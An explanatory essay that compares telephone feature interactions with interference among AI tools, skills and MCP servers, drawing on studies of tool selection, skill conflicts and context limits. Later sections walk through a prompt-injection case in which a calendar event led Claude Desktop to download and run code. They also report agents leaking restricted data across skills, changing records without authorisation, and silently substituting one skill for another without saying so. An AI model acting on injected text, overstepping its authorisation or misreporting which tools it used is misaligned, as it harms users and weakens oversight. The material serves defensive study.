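The six rules have little in common. For steering, the resolver takes the average of the requests, again putting the driver first. For brake pressure, it puts safety features ahead of the driver and takes the highest request, or the average if the car is swaying. For the warning chime, it chooses the most urgent sound. Taking the lowest value would be dangerous for the brakes and meaningless for steering, where the requests may be in opposite directions. Averaging can be dangerous too, because if two features tried to steer around an obstacle on opposite sides, the average could take the car straight into it.

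Only somebody who understands cars can write such rules, and Bocovich and Atlee did not test whether theirs were good. They wanted to show that their language could express the rules, and it could. They state that for their purposes it did not matter whether they had correctly understood how the features should work together.

Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, tested this approach in a driving simulator with 15 features and found that a rule that makes sense at each moment can behave badly over time. With cruise control set to 100 km/h and a speed limit of 90, the car's speed kept rising past the limit and falling back, because the limiter acted only after each violation. The researchers fixed this by letting a feature set an upper bound as well as a target. They also had to send the steering resolver's result to the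 speed resolver, since a safe speed depends on how sharply the car is turning. They left out anti-lock braking and similar features, which need finely tuned control that a general default is unlikely to provide.

The case for putting people first is stronger in homes than in the car, where the safety features outrank the driver on the brakes. In *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015), Zave and two colleagues give each feature a separate priority for each device it controls. On a door lock, they generally rank features that help someone operate the lock by hand above purely automatic ones, because a person is waiting. A feature that locks the door when it detects an intruder also ranks below the manual ones, because it is likely to raise many false alarms and, even when it is right, the people there have more information about the situation than it does.

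Kästner and colleagues think default rules work well because they contain knowledge of one kind of system, and are hard to transfer to another for the same reason. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) describes a different way to avoid discarding the losing feature's request. The system relaxes the conflicting features' requirements so that each is still partly met. The researchers built a prototype on a drone's autopilot software. The approach suits requirements that can be met to varying degrees, such as keeping a distance, but it is harder to see how a network could partly block a call.

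All these designs make behaviour predictable, but a fixed rule gives the same result for the same features and settings, even when users want different things. DFC's router always applies the features of the number to which a call is forwarded. That is right if Alice forwards her calls to Bob because he is her secretary, but wrong if she has only borrowed his office, and no reordering of the boxes could distinguish the two cases. According to Kästner and colleagues, Android by default asks the user when several apps could handle a request, such as playing a video, because its designers cannot know which one the user wants. This works because the person using the phone knows the answer. When a call is forwarded, however, the person on the line is the caller, who doesn't know why Alice or Bob switched the forwarding on.

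## AI tools that compete for the model's choice and context

In a network built on DFC, an engineer can read the precedence list and tell which feature will handle a call. An AI assistant usually has no such list, and the model chooses a tool each time from the descriptions in its context window. Adding a connector changes the text the model reads before every later choice, including choices unrelated to that connector.

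Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable one at a time make the assistant less effective together, for example because it takes more steps, recovers badly from errors or fails the task. The test for telephone features is whether each one still meets its own requirement. The two tests can give different results, because an assistant can finish a task although one of its skills has lost its effect, and it can become slow and expensive while every tool works as described.

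A later guide for developers, Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026), sorts the conflicts into three types:

- Vocabulary collisions: two tools have similar descriptions. If one offers to "manage authentication settings" and the other to "configure identity and access", a request to set up logins matches both.
- Guidance conflicts: two authors give contradictory instructions. A tool's description may require version 3 of a software library while the team's own instruction file requires version 2.
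- Resource competition: several extensions respond to the same kind of request, such as "deploy". The model may call all of them, call the wrong one, or call one and assume that it did the work of the others.

The third type resembles the clash between call waiting and call forwarding on busy. The guide doesn't include figures on how often each type occurs, but other researchers have measured parts of the problem.

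### Tools that look alike

For the 2025 survey, Microsoft's researchers collected MCP servers from two public registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. They started each server and discarded those that were empty, failed to launch or duplicated another. This left 1,470 servers with 12,643 tools.

Of these tools, 775 (about 6 per cent) shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers, followed by "get_user" and "execute_query" on 11 each. The count covers whole registries, so it measures possible clashes. The number of users who encounter one depends on which servers they install together.

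Identical names are also the easiest case to catch. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the same survey, Easterbrook and Payne explain that model providers reject any request containing two tools with the same name. Some harnesses, including Claude Code, avoid the error by adding a prefix to each name.

Similar tool names don't trigger an error message. The survey lists "web_search", "websearch" and "google_search" among many others. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* says that models often pick the wrong tool when names are as similar as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

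Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested what determines which tool a model chooses when several do the same job. In a large collection of MCP tools, they found 169 named "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters (the inputs a tool accepts). They then built versions of tools that differed in only one respect, either the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus chose among these versions for five tasks.

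The order of the list can also affect the choice, so the researchers estimated both effects together with a standard model of choice:

Pr(tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j).

Here x_i is 1 if tool i has the more common version of the field and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of having that version, and γ_i is the effect of position i. For GPT-5.4 mini on the email task, β was 4.13 when the tools differed in their parameters. If two tools are in equally good positions, the model is therefore about 62 times as likely to choose the one that calls its address field "to" as the one that calls it "recipient_id", since e^4.13 ≈ 62.

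Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect overall, although they are meant to tell the model how to call a tool it has already chosen. When two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, the five models picked the version with "recipient_id" in 1 to 10 per cent of trials and a version with "receiver" in 35 to 51 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" reads like a request for an identification number, which the user hadn't given.

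Names mattered less, and the models often chose by position in the list instead. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one listed in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. A difference in function could outweigh position. When the user asked to copy somebody in and only one email tool accepted a copy address, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

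The experiment was simpler than ordinary use because the models never ran the tools and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. It still shows how one tool author can take calls away from another by renaming a field, without changing what either tool does.

A model's choice between competing tools matters most when one can do more damage than another. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gave models overlapping tools and counted how often they picked one with more power than the task needed. The rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B.

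### Two skills for the same job

The model first receives only the name and a short description of each skill, and it loads a skill's full instructions after choosing it. A rule that appears only in the full instructions therefore can't influence the choice.

*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "checkpoint", which saves a programmer's progress. The skill forbids any change to the state of git, the program that records versions of the code. With only this skill installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a handoff note and left git unchanged. When the researchers added a similar skill by another author, the model used that one instead, committed the work to git and did not name the skill in its reply. A test that checked only whether the task was completed would have passed both runs.

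Yan and colleagues worked out which skills Claude Code would load together in 20,947 public code repositories, and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills loads alongside another that does the same job. Projects often copy whole collections of skills, so the overlap may be unintentional.

The researchers ran 312 pairs on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. For each installed skill, they listed its "core functions", requirements in its text that a competent model would not normally meet without it. The models used the installed skill in about 70 per cent of runs when it was alone and about 50 per cent when a similar skill was present. Task completion did not fall, but the share of core functions the models met, counting only those found only in the installed skill, fell by 5.6 percentage points. This is an average over all runs, including those in which the model still used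 the installed skill.

Users would rarely notice the substitution. The similar skill replaced the installed one in 113 runs, and only one of the final replies in those runs included the name of the skill used.

Reversing the order of the two skills changed the use of the installed one by only 0.6 points, although position had a strong effect on tools. This is probably because Li and colleagues' tools were identical except in one field, whereas real skills have different descriptions. When their tools differed in all four fields at once, position mattered less than parameters for the four models with precise estimates.

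Most of the loss in Yan and colleagues' runs came from models that never opened the installed skill. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, removed that possibility by putting the full text of both skills into the context window. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as commit messages and bug reports. Each skill had six rules that a program could check, and one worked example. One rule contradicted a rule in the other skill, one was the same in both, and one could be followed together with its counterpart only by arranging the text carefully. The remaining three were unrelated to the other skill.

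With one skill loaded, the models followed 93 to 99 per cent of its rules. With the second skill also loaded, they followed 61 to 62 per cent, and this held for all seven models, from the small Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. Most outputs came close to following all six rules of one skill and only the shared rule of the other, which would score 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. In 45 to 78 per cent of outputs, the model followed all three independent rules of one skill and none of the other's.

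Razmara and colleagues traced most of this to the worked examples. Each example showed an output that followed only its own skill, and the models copied the format. Without the examples, one skill still took over in 7 to 41 per cent of outputs on the six models they tested this way. Load order often determined which skill took over, but the effect varied by model. The first skill accounted for 77 per cent of the takeovers on GPT-4.1 but only 3 per cent on Phi-4-mini.

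An unrelated skill had no effect, so the loss came from the similarity and not from the extra text. However, the researchers deliberately wrote the skills to conflict, and they tested models older than Opus 5. *SkillFusion* (2026) found that redundant instructions also caused losses, though direct conflicts caused larger ones.

### A limited context window

Every tool definition the harness loads takes up tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, even if the model never calls the tool. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for the 58 tools of five common servers, including GitHub and Slack, before the user had typed anything. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that tool definitions filled 70 per cent of a 200,000-token context window in a deployment at PayPal.

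More than half of the servers in the 2025 survey offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256, and the next ten offered more than 100 each. OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools at the time, and OpenAI suggested using fewer than 20. The largest server alone would therefore exceed the limit, and six servers with four tools each would exceed the suggested number.

A tool's output also stays in the context window, leaving less room for everything that comes later. If a search returns the full text of twenty documents, the harness may have to summarise or delete earlier text to make room for results from the calendar and email tools. MCP does not limit the length of a tool's output. Half the tools that the researchers could test returned 98 tokens or fewer, but the mean was 4,431 because a few returned far more. The longest answers averaged 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5's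 window of 400,000. Sixteen tools returned more than 128,000 tokens, the size of GPT-4o's window.

These output lengths come from successful calls to 1,312 tools, about a tenth of those in the registry. GPT-4.1 wrote the test calls automatically, and many popular servers require a login that the test program did not have. Servers behind logins, such as company databases and mailboxes, could return longer or shorter answers than those tested.

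When the context window fills up, the harness may shorten descriptions or drop tools judged irrelevant, according to Microsoft's 2026 guide. Yan and colleagues measured one such limit in Claude Code, which reserves 1 per cent of the window for the list of skills. For Opus 5 this came to 6,000 characters. At that setting, 95.8 per cent of the lists in their main experiment would have lost the description of at least one of the two skills under test. They raised the limit to 20,000 characters to make the comparison fair, so their results leave out this source of interference. With the default setting, installing one skill could remove another's description from the model's context. The pizza order failed in a similar way, except that the scarce resource was the database query.

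Long lists also make models more likely to choose nothing. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that as tool definitions took up more of the context window, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 per cent. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found the main drop between 1 and 10. With the larger libraries, the model used no skill in most failed runs and rarely chose the wrong one. This resembles the missed trigger in the telephone network.

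### Two routes to the same service

Microsoft's main example of interference involves Magentic-One, an assistant made of several cooperating agents, including one that browses the web and one that runs commands in a terminal. If a developer adds another agent that uses the MCP server from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the assistant can attempt any GitHub task through the website, the git command or the server.

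The first difficulty is that the assistant must choose a route again at every step of the task. The second is that each route can have its own record of where the work stands. If the browsing agent opens a new branch (a separate line of work on the same code) on the website, the terminal stays on the old one. If the assistant then assumes that the switch applied everywhere and saves a change from the terminal, the change goes to the old branch. Permissions can differ too, because logging in to the MCP server does not log in the browser.

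Every tool here works as its author intended. The failure resembles the case of call waiting at both ends of a call, where the two copies had different information about the state of the call. Microsoft offers the GitHub case as an illustration and did not measure how often it occurs. Payne adds that the makers of Magentic-One could once fix such a problem by changing any part of the system, because they had built all of it. When users add servers written by other people, no one can change every part.

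### Interaction or a fixed cost

Adding a part can make a system worse because the part is harmful by itself, which a test of that part alone would reveal, or because it interacts badly with other parts, as telephone features did. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment that can distinguish these two causes. It tested all 32 subsets of five components that developers often give a model: planning instructions, a tool interface, a working memory, a format for reasoning and a prompt to reflect after each step. One author wrote every component as a block of prompt text, so these are not third-party tools, but they share a context window in the same way.

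On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the small model Llama 3.1 8B did best with the tool interface alone, scoring 0.233 over ten repetitions against 0.177 with all five components. Liu calls this a 32 per cent loss, which is the gap as a share of the lower score. As a share of the higher score, it is 24 per cent. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the best subset beat the full set by 19 per cent, but this was a single run and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with anywhere from one to five components.

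Liu then tried to predict the 8B model's 32 scores with two formulas. In the first, each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

f(S) = c + Σ_i w_i s_i,

where s_i is 1 if component i is present, w_i is its effect and c is the starting score. The second formula adds a term J_ij s_i s_j for each pair, so that two components can have an effect together beyond their separate effects. When Liu fitted the formulas to all but one of the scores and predicted the one left out, the first explained 87 per cent of the variation and the second 75 per cent. The pair terms mostly fitted noise.

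This suggests that much of the loss came from individual components on their own. Planning, the clearest case, lowered the model's score from 0.047 to 0.010 by itself, so a developer who tested it alone would have found the problem.

The comparison of formulas overstates the evidence against interactions. By a calculation from Liu's list of scores, the presence or absence of the tool interface explains about 86 per cent of the variation. Combinations without the tool interface scored close to zero, partly because that interface also contained the command for submitting an answer. Any formula that captures this effect will fit well, regardless of other effects. The second formula also estimates 16 parameters from 32 scores, which are too few to measure small pair effects. Liu did find components whose effect changed sign. For example, the reasoning format lowered the score when added to the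 tool interface alone but raised it when planning and reflection were also present. None of the largest such reversals was statistically significant by itself.

Yan and colleagues' experiment with skills separates the two effects more cleanly, because they also tested an unrelated skill. Installing it beside the original lowered the original's use by 5.9 points, while installing a similar skill lowered it by 19.9. The first figure is roughly the effect of adding any skill. The other 14 points of the larger drop are due to the two skills doing the same job, which is a feature interaction in the telephone sense.

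A skill can also cause failures on its own. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 307 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a skill than in another run of the same task with no skill or a different one. In 125 cases the agent failed a task that it completed in the other run, and in 182 it succeeded but used far more tokens or time.

Only 2 of the 125 failures came from a skill that was irrelevant to the task. In 86, the skill was on the right subject but led the agent to get a required part wrong or leave it out. One task was to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent calculated the plain ratio, so its answers were about a hundred times too small. In another 24, the agent built something plausible but put it in the wrong place. Most of the extra cost came from unnecessary work, above all repeated testing that a skill's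 checklist had made mandatory.

Dong and colleagues searched for failures, so their figures describe causes and don't show how often skills do harm. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) gives a better idea of how often they do. Of 98 software engineering skills, 92 had no detectable effect on whether the agent met the requirements, four improved the results and two made them worse. A skill with no measurable benefit can still take up context or replace a better one.

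### What stronger models change

More capable models generally cope better with irrelevant material. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found this by letting agents search a collection with no skills written for their tasks. *SkillCoach* (2026) added distracting skills beside the right ones, and *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave models a tool and a question that did not require it.

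| What the model received | Model | Score without it | Score with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only general-purpose skills | Claude | 35.4% of tasks | 38.4% | *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* |
| Only general-purpose skills | Kimi | 21.8% of tasks | 19.8% | *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* |
| Distracting skills | Qwen3.5-9B | 92.0 for choosing the right skill | 44.0 | *SkillCoach* |
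| An unneeded tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% of questions answered | 65.6% | *When Tools Get in the Way* |
| An unneeded tool | GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% of questions answered | 94.6% | *When Tools Get in the Way* |
| An unneeded tool | Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% of questions answered | 100% | *When Tools Get in the Way* |

The results for the unneeded tool do not fit the pattern. GPT-OSS 20B is a small model and hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest of the three Gemini models in the test, stopped answering about a third of the questions. How a developer trained a model to treat tools probably matters here, as well as how capable the model is. The added tool also damaged the basic service, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer nearly every question before it had the tool.

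Similar skills still compete in newer models. Opus 5 often read both skills, and it lost none of the installed skill's exclusive functions when it opened the similar one first, while Haiku 4.5 lost 22.1 points. But over all runs, adding the similar skill significantly reduced those functions on all three models, including Opus 5. In a check on GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, the similar skill lowered use of the installed one by 18.2 points, almost the same as for the Claude models.

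A stronger model may not solve this, because the descriptions don't record which of the two skills the user prefers. The same problem arose in the telephone network with Alice's forwarded calls. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or the other strongest models of December 2026, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

### Loading tools on demand

Harnesses can also keep most tool definitions out of the context window. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and a few tools that it needs often. When it needs another, it searches the names, descriptions and parameters of the remaining tools, and the system loads the full definitions of the matches. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, reported in November 2025, the search tool raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. Opus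 4.5 gained less because it was already better at choosing tools.

Long lists of tools remain a problem despite the search tool. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and says that models get worse at picking the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are available. It gives the same range for all models and no measurements for any of them. It also says that searching typically cuts the tokens spent on tool definitions by more than 85 per cent, because the system loads only three to five tools for a request.

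When an agent has too many tools for their definitions to fit in its context window, it has to load them on demand. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent based on a Qwen model with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. With all the definitions in the window, the agent completed nine of ten tasks at each of the first two sizes but none at 2,000, because the definitions no longer fit. When it called the tools by writing code instead, it completed nine of ten at 2,000. Ten tasks are too few to detect small differences, but the definitions would overflow the window whichever tasks were used.

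Loading tools on demand adds a new way to fail, because the model can't choose a tool if the search misses it. This happens when the tool's description lacks the words in the query. *Beyond Plain MCP* also tested a system that first picked a subset of candidate tools. The subset included the needed tools 65 per cent of the time with 200 tools and 44 per cent with 2,000. Grouping tools by function may help. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) added 30 and then 50 random tools to those given to GPT-5.6-Luna, and found that the advantage of searching by group over using a flat list increased as the list grew.

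A search can easily discard random extra tools, but it has more trouble with similar ones. Anthropic's search returns up to five matches by default. In a catalogue with many tools called "send_email", a query for sending email could return five of them, and the model would again have to choose between near-identical descriptions.

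## AI tools that act on each other's output

Besides competing for a request before they run, tools can interact through their output, because the model uses the result of one call to write the next. Suppose a company asks its assistant to send a job candidate's details to an outside recruiter. A search tool finds the interview notes, which include a salary limit and a remark that the limit is for internal use. A report-writing skill condenses the notes to one page, keeping the limit but dropping the remark. The email tool then sends the page to the recruiter.

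The search found the right notes, the summary was accurate, and the email went to the address the model supplied. But the harness passed every result to the model as plain text, with no separate record of who may see each fact or what they may use it for. The restriction appeared only as a sentence in the notes, and the summary left it out. Originating call screening (OCS) failed in much the same way when forwarding redirected the call without passing along A's screening list.

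Text passed between tools can lose its restrictions, and the model may also give it more authority than it should have. For example, the model may treat one tool's recommendation as approval for another tool to act, or a stranger's words as a request from the user.

### A calendar event that led to running code

A stranger's words had this effect in a case that LayerX, a browser security company, made public in February 2026. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* concerns Claude Desktop, the desktop application for Anthropic's assistant. Users can add desktop extensions, which are MCP servers that install with one click and run on the user's computer. They run without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), so they can read the user's files and run commands.

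LayerX's test combined a Google Calendar connector with Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands:

1. Somebody writes instructions into a calendar event, saying to download some code and run it.
2. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it".
3. Claude calls the calendar connector, which returns the text of the event.
4. Claude takes the instructions to be what the user wants done and calls Desktop Commander.
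5. The computer downloads the code and runs it, without asking the user to confirm.

LayerX points out that a human assistant would have understood the request to be about the schedule. It rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 and estimated that it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company as saying that it "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which local servers to run and give them permission. A spokesperson added that the user must have installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and compared this to installing any third-party software.

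The two accounts are compatible. No prompt appeared because the user had turned prompts off earlier. The disagreement is about what that permission covered. Someone who lets a tool run commands without asking is probably thinking of commands that serve their own requests, not commands in a stranger's calendar event. The comparison with third-party software applies to the risk of a malicious or badly made extension, but Desktop Commander did only what its users install it to do.

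Anthropic's documentation describes a directory of extensions the company has reviewed, and administrators of team and enterprise plans can limit their staff to an approved list. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), in June 2026 the edition of Claude Desktop for organisations that get the model through another provider stopped installing extensions from local files. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* explains that administrators of this edition can set each tool on a server they manage to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". Setting a command tool to "ask" would bring back the prompt before step 5.

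These controls determine which tools a user has and whether a tool needs approval. They don't limit what Claude may do with calendar text once both tools are installed and allowed. The automatic mode in Claude's Chrome extension, a different product, comes closer to addressing the problem. Anthropic says it reviews each action for safety and blocks those it judges unsafe.

### The attacker's text and the path it took

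The calendar event is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into content that a model will read. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that models follow instructions in content and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. But the malicious text could run code only because both tools were installed. The calendar connector brought the event to Claude, and Desktop Commander gave Claude access to the command line. With only the calendar connector, Claude could at worst have interfered with the calendar.

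An earlier flaw in Claude's extensions was in the extensions' own code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Koi Security researchers found three of Anthropic's extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, open to attack through web content. A tester could find that flaw by examining one package, and the package's author could repair it. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution* advises users to update to version 0.1.9 or later. In the calendar case, by contrast, the connector returned the event correctly and Desktop Commander ran the command it received, so neither had a bug to repair.

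The MCP blog calls the code execution tool the "linchpin" of the attack, because a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. That instruction could have come from an email or a web page instead of the calendar event. The blog still concludes that risk is a property of the session as a whole, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

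An attacker can also steal data without a command line. The blog cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of abilities that together make data theft possible: reading private information, reading text from outsiders and sending information out. A tool for searching email gives an agent the first two, because a mailbox holds both private messages and messages from strangers. The tool becomes dangerous if the agent has another tool that can send information out.

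### Rules broken without an attacker

Nobody attacked the company in the example of the candidate's salary limit, yet the assistant still broke a rule. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, a study from October 2026, call this kind of failure a Conflict of Skills. Let Ω be everything that happened in one run, c a rule that the assistant must follow, and w a chain of operations in the run. S(w) is the set of skills that those operations belong to. A conflict exists if, for some c and w,

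c(Ω) = 0, Dep_c(w) = 1, |S(w)| ≥ 2, and CheckPass(s) = 1 for every skill s in S(w).

The run broke the rule partly because the operations in the chain reused each other's output. The chain involved at least two skills, each of which had passed a security check by itself. The reused output can be material, such as a file, or a judgement, such as a score. Using two skills one after the other isn't enough without this reuse.

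This standard is weaker than the one for telephone features, where each feature had to satisfy its requirement when running alone. The security check scans a skill's instructions, scripts and other files for hidden attacks or undeclared behaviour but doesn't run the skill, so a skill could pass and still cause violations on its own.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happened by running 60 tasks twice, once giving the assistant all the skills for the task and once giving it only one of them. The request, the model and the permissions stayed the same. All the skills came from ClawHub, a public registry, and the requests named the skills or steps to use. The assistant broke a rule in 41 of the 60 runs with several skills and in 5 of the 60 with one. It completed 55 tasks in each condition, so task completion again did not reveal the problem.

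The researchers chose combinations that they expected to fail, so the 41 violations do not show how common such conflicts are. The control tested only one skill from each combination, so another skill in the combination might have caused the violation by itself.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, avoided this gap by testing each skill in a pair alone. One skill could only find a target, and the other could act on a target, for example by changing a device's settings. A run counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target that the first had found. Over 150 cases, the average rate of harm across nine models was 0 per cent with only the finding skill, 1.4 per cent with only the acting skill and 33.6 per cent with both. The rate with both skills varied widely between models. It was 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3 per cent for Opus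 4.6, 48.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 91.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.

### Four ways a limit gets lost

Zheng and colleagues identified four mechanisms. Their detailed cases come from recruiting, with invented candidates.

Security-context attenuation is the loss of access restrictions as AI skills pass information to one another. In one example, an assistant had to prepare a candidate's file for an outside partner. One skill collected the material, another organised the interview evidence into a report, and a third sent the result. The file that reached the partner still contained internal review conclusions and an exception to the salary band, because the limits on who could see them were lost in the rewriting.

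In the same run, the assistant also converted the report into a packet that the partner's system would accept. Each step was useful, but together they made it possible for internal notes to leave the company. The researchers call this semantic interface bridging.

In semantic authority promotion, an assistant treats advice from a skill as permission to act. For example, one skill assessed how well a candidate fitted a job, a second recommended a final interview, and a third could update the company's applicant records. The assistant moved the candidate to the final interview stage in the records, although the system showed no valid authorisation for the change.

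In what the researchers call target/action binding drift, an assistant treats the justification for one action as justification for a different one. In one case, an assistant found files relevant to scheduling an interview, made a document from them and submitted it to an external workspace. The files' relevance was a reason to use them for the scheduling, but not to disclose them to that recipient. The request included a warning not to treat relevance as authorisation.

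In all three cases, the user asked for the final step, whether that was updating the records, delivering the packet or submitting the document. An employee might reasonably take the same request from a manager as approval. The runs broke the rules because nobody had given the separate authorisation that the rules required. The cases are therefore less convincing as examples of bad judgement by the model, but they still show that none of the skills checked for the authorisation.

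Xie and colleagues measured how much an endorsement can change a model's decisions. They gave five models 401 opportunities each to install a harmful package. Without an endorsement, four models never installed it and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 5.5 per cent of trials. When a review skill had already endorsed the package, the average installation rate rose to 83.9 per cent. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 25.2 per cent, and the other four were above 96 per cent. Because the package was harmful, the test shows only what happens when the reviewer is wrong or dishonest.

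The effect was smaller when the models had to approve or reject risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. On average, ten models approved 15.7 per cent of these requests after reading unrelated text and 34.0 per cent after a skill had given a favourable but explicitly non-binding assessment. Not all of this increase came from combining skills, because an ordinary description of a related task, with no advising skill, raised the rate to 27.0 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the rate was slightly lower after either the description or the assessment than after unrelated text.

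### How often it happened in ordinary sets of skills

The controlled tasks specified which skills the assistant should use. For their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues wrote 288 business tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business, and let the assistant choose the skills. Each field had its own pool of 49 to 73 public skills, all of which had passed the security check. Five models ran every task once in each of three harnesses, for 4,320 runs. An AI judge counted a violation only if something had actually happened, such as restricted information reaching an unauthorised recipient. Reporting or recommending an action did not count.

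The assistants broke a rule in 1,513 of the runs, or 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 had the lowest rate in two of the three harnesses, at about 20 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4 reached 52 per cent in one of them.

Some of these violations may have nothing to do with combining skills. The 35 per cent covers every broken rule, and the main experiment did not repeat the tasks with one skill or none. A model can leak a document using only the harness's own tools, and in about 10 per cent of the runs the assistant did not open any skill. The researchers also designed each task around a particular risk, so the rate in ordinary office work may differ.

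Adding two or three skills that had passed the same security check to each pool raised the rate to 58 per cent. The number of skills does not explain this increase. In one harness, adding the same number of randomly chosen skills lowered the rate from 32 to 26 per cent, although the researchers tried only one random selection.

### Checking each action before it happens

Zheng and colleagues also built a guard, a program in the harness that intervenes when the assistant is about to send information out, change stored records or run code. It resembles a feature manager in that it can stop an action without changing any of the skills. The guard makes two checks:

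- **Flow:** may this information go to this recipient for this purpose, considering where it came from?
- **Authorisation:** does an approval exist for this action, on this object, for this purpose?

Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and GPT-5 interprets ambiguous text. The action goes ahead only if both checks succeed. Otherwise the guard blocks it, asks for confirmation or reports an error. In the applicant records example, the recommendation of a final interview would fail the authorisation check because it does not approve a change to the record.

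The researchers tested the guard on the 72 recruiting tasks in one harness, OpenClaw, with all five models. Violations fell from 235 of 360 runs (65.3 per cent) to 24 (6.7 per cent). The 65.3 per cent rate comes from the pool with the added skills. Without those skills, the rate for the same tasks and harness was 41.7 per cent, and the researchers did not test the guard on that pool. They reused the unguarded results from the main experiment rather than running that condition again.

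Blocking accounts for only part of the fall in violations from 65.3 to 6.7 per cent. In the guarded runs, the assistant attempted a forbidden action in 139 cases. The guard stopped 115 of these, or about 83 per cent, and let 24 through. In the other 221 runs, the assistant made no effective attempt to break a rule. Qwen3.6 is the clearest example, with 40 violations in 72 runs without the guard and none with it, although the guard recorded a valid block in only two runs. The 83 per cent is therefore a better measure of the guard's accuracy than the fall in violations.

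The guard did little harm to legitimate work. When the assistant had the necessary authorisation for similar tasks, it completed 66.7 per cent of them without the guard and 65.0 per cent with it. The guard wrongly blocked an action in 12 of 360 runs, all with DeepSeek-V4 or MiniMax-M3.

These results also depend on what information the guard has. The test environment had written policies and trusted records of who had approved what. Someone using an assistant at home usually has neither, and a guard can't enforce a sharing limit that the user never wrote down.

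### What attackers change

Most telephone feature interactions arose between customers and companies who meant no harm, though there were exceptions, such as the child who forwarded the home line to get past a parent's block. People who wanted to cause trouble also had limited means, since what a caller says during a call does not change where a forwarding feature sends it. An AI assistant, however, reads a stranger's words in the same context window as the user's request, so whoever wrote an email or calendar event can try to direct the user's tools without having written any of them.

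If interactions occur by accident, a combination that fails once in ten thousand calls is a minor problem, but an attacker will search for that combination and trigger it on purpose. Attackers can also create combinations by publishing their own skills, if they persuade people to install them.

### Why scanning each package cannot find these failures

Registries usually scan skills one at a time, so a skill gets the same result whatever else the user has installed. If the scanner accepts one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the internet, it accepts them for a user who installs both. To prevent the combination, the scanner would have to reject one of the skills for everyone, including people for whom it is harmless.

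Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how often this matters. They described each skill by which of eight capabilities it has, and listed ten combinations that a single skill should not have. For instance, if skill A can read files and skill B can send data, then

Cap(A) = {read}, Cap(B) = {send}, Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B) = {read, send}.

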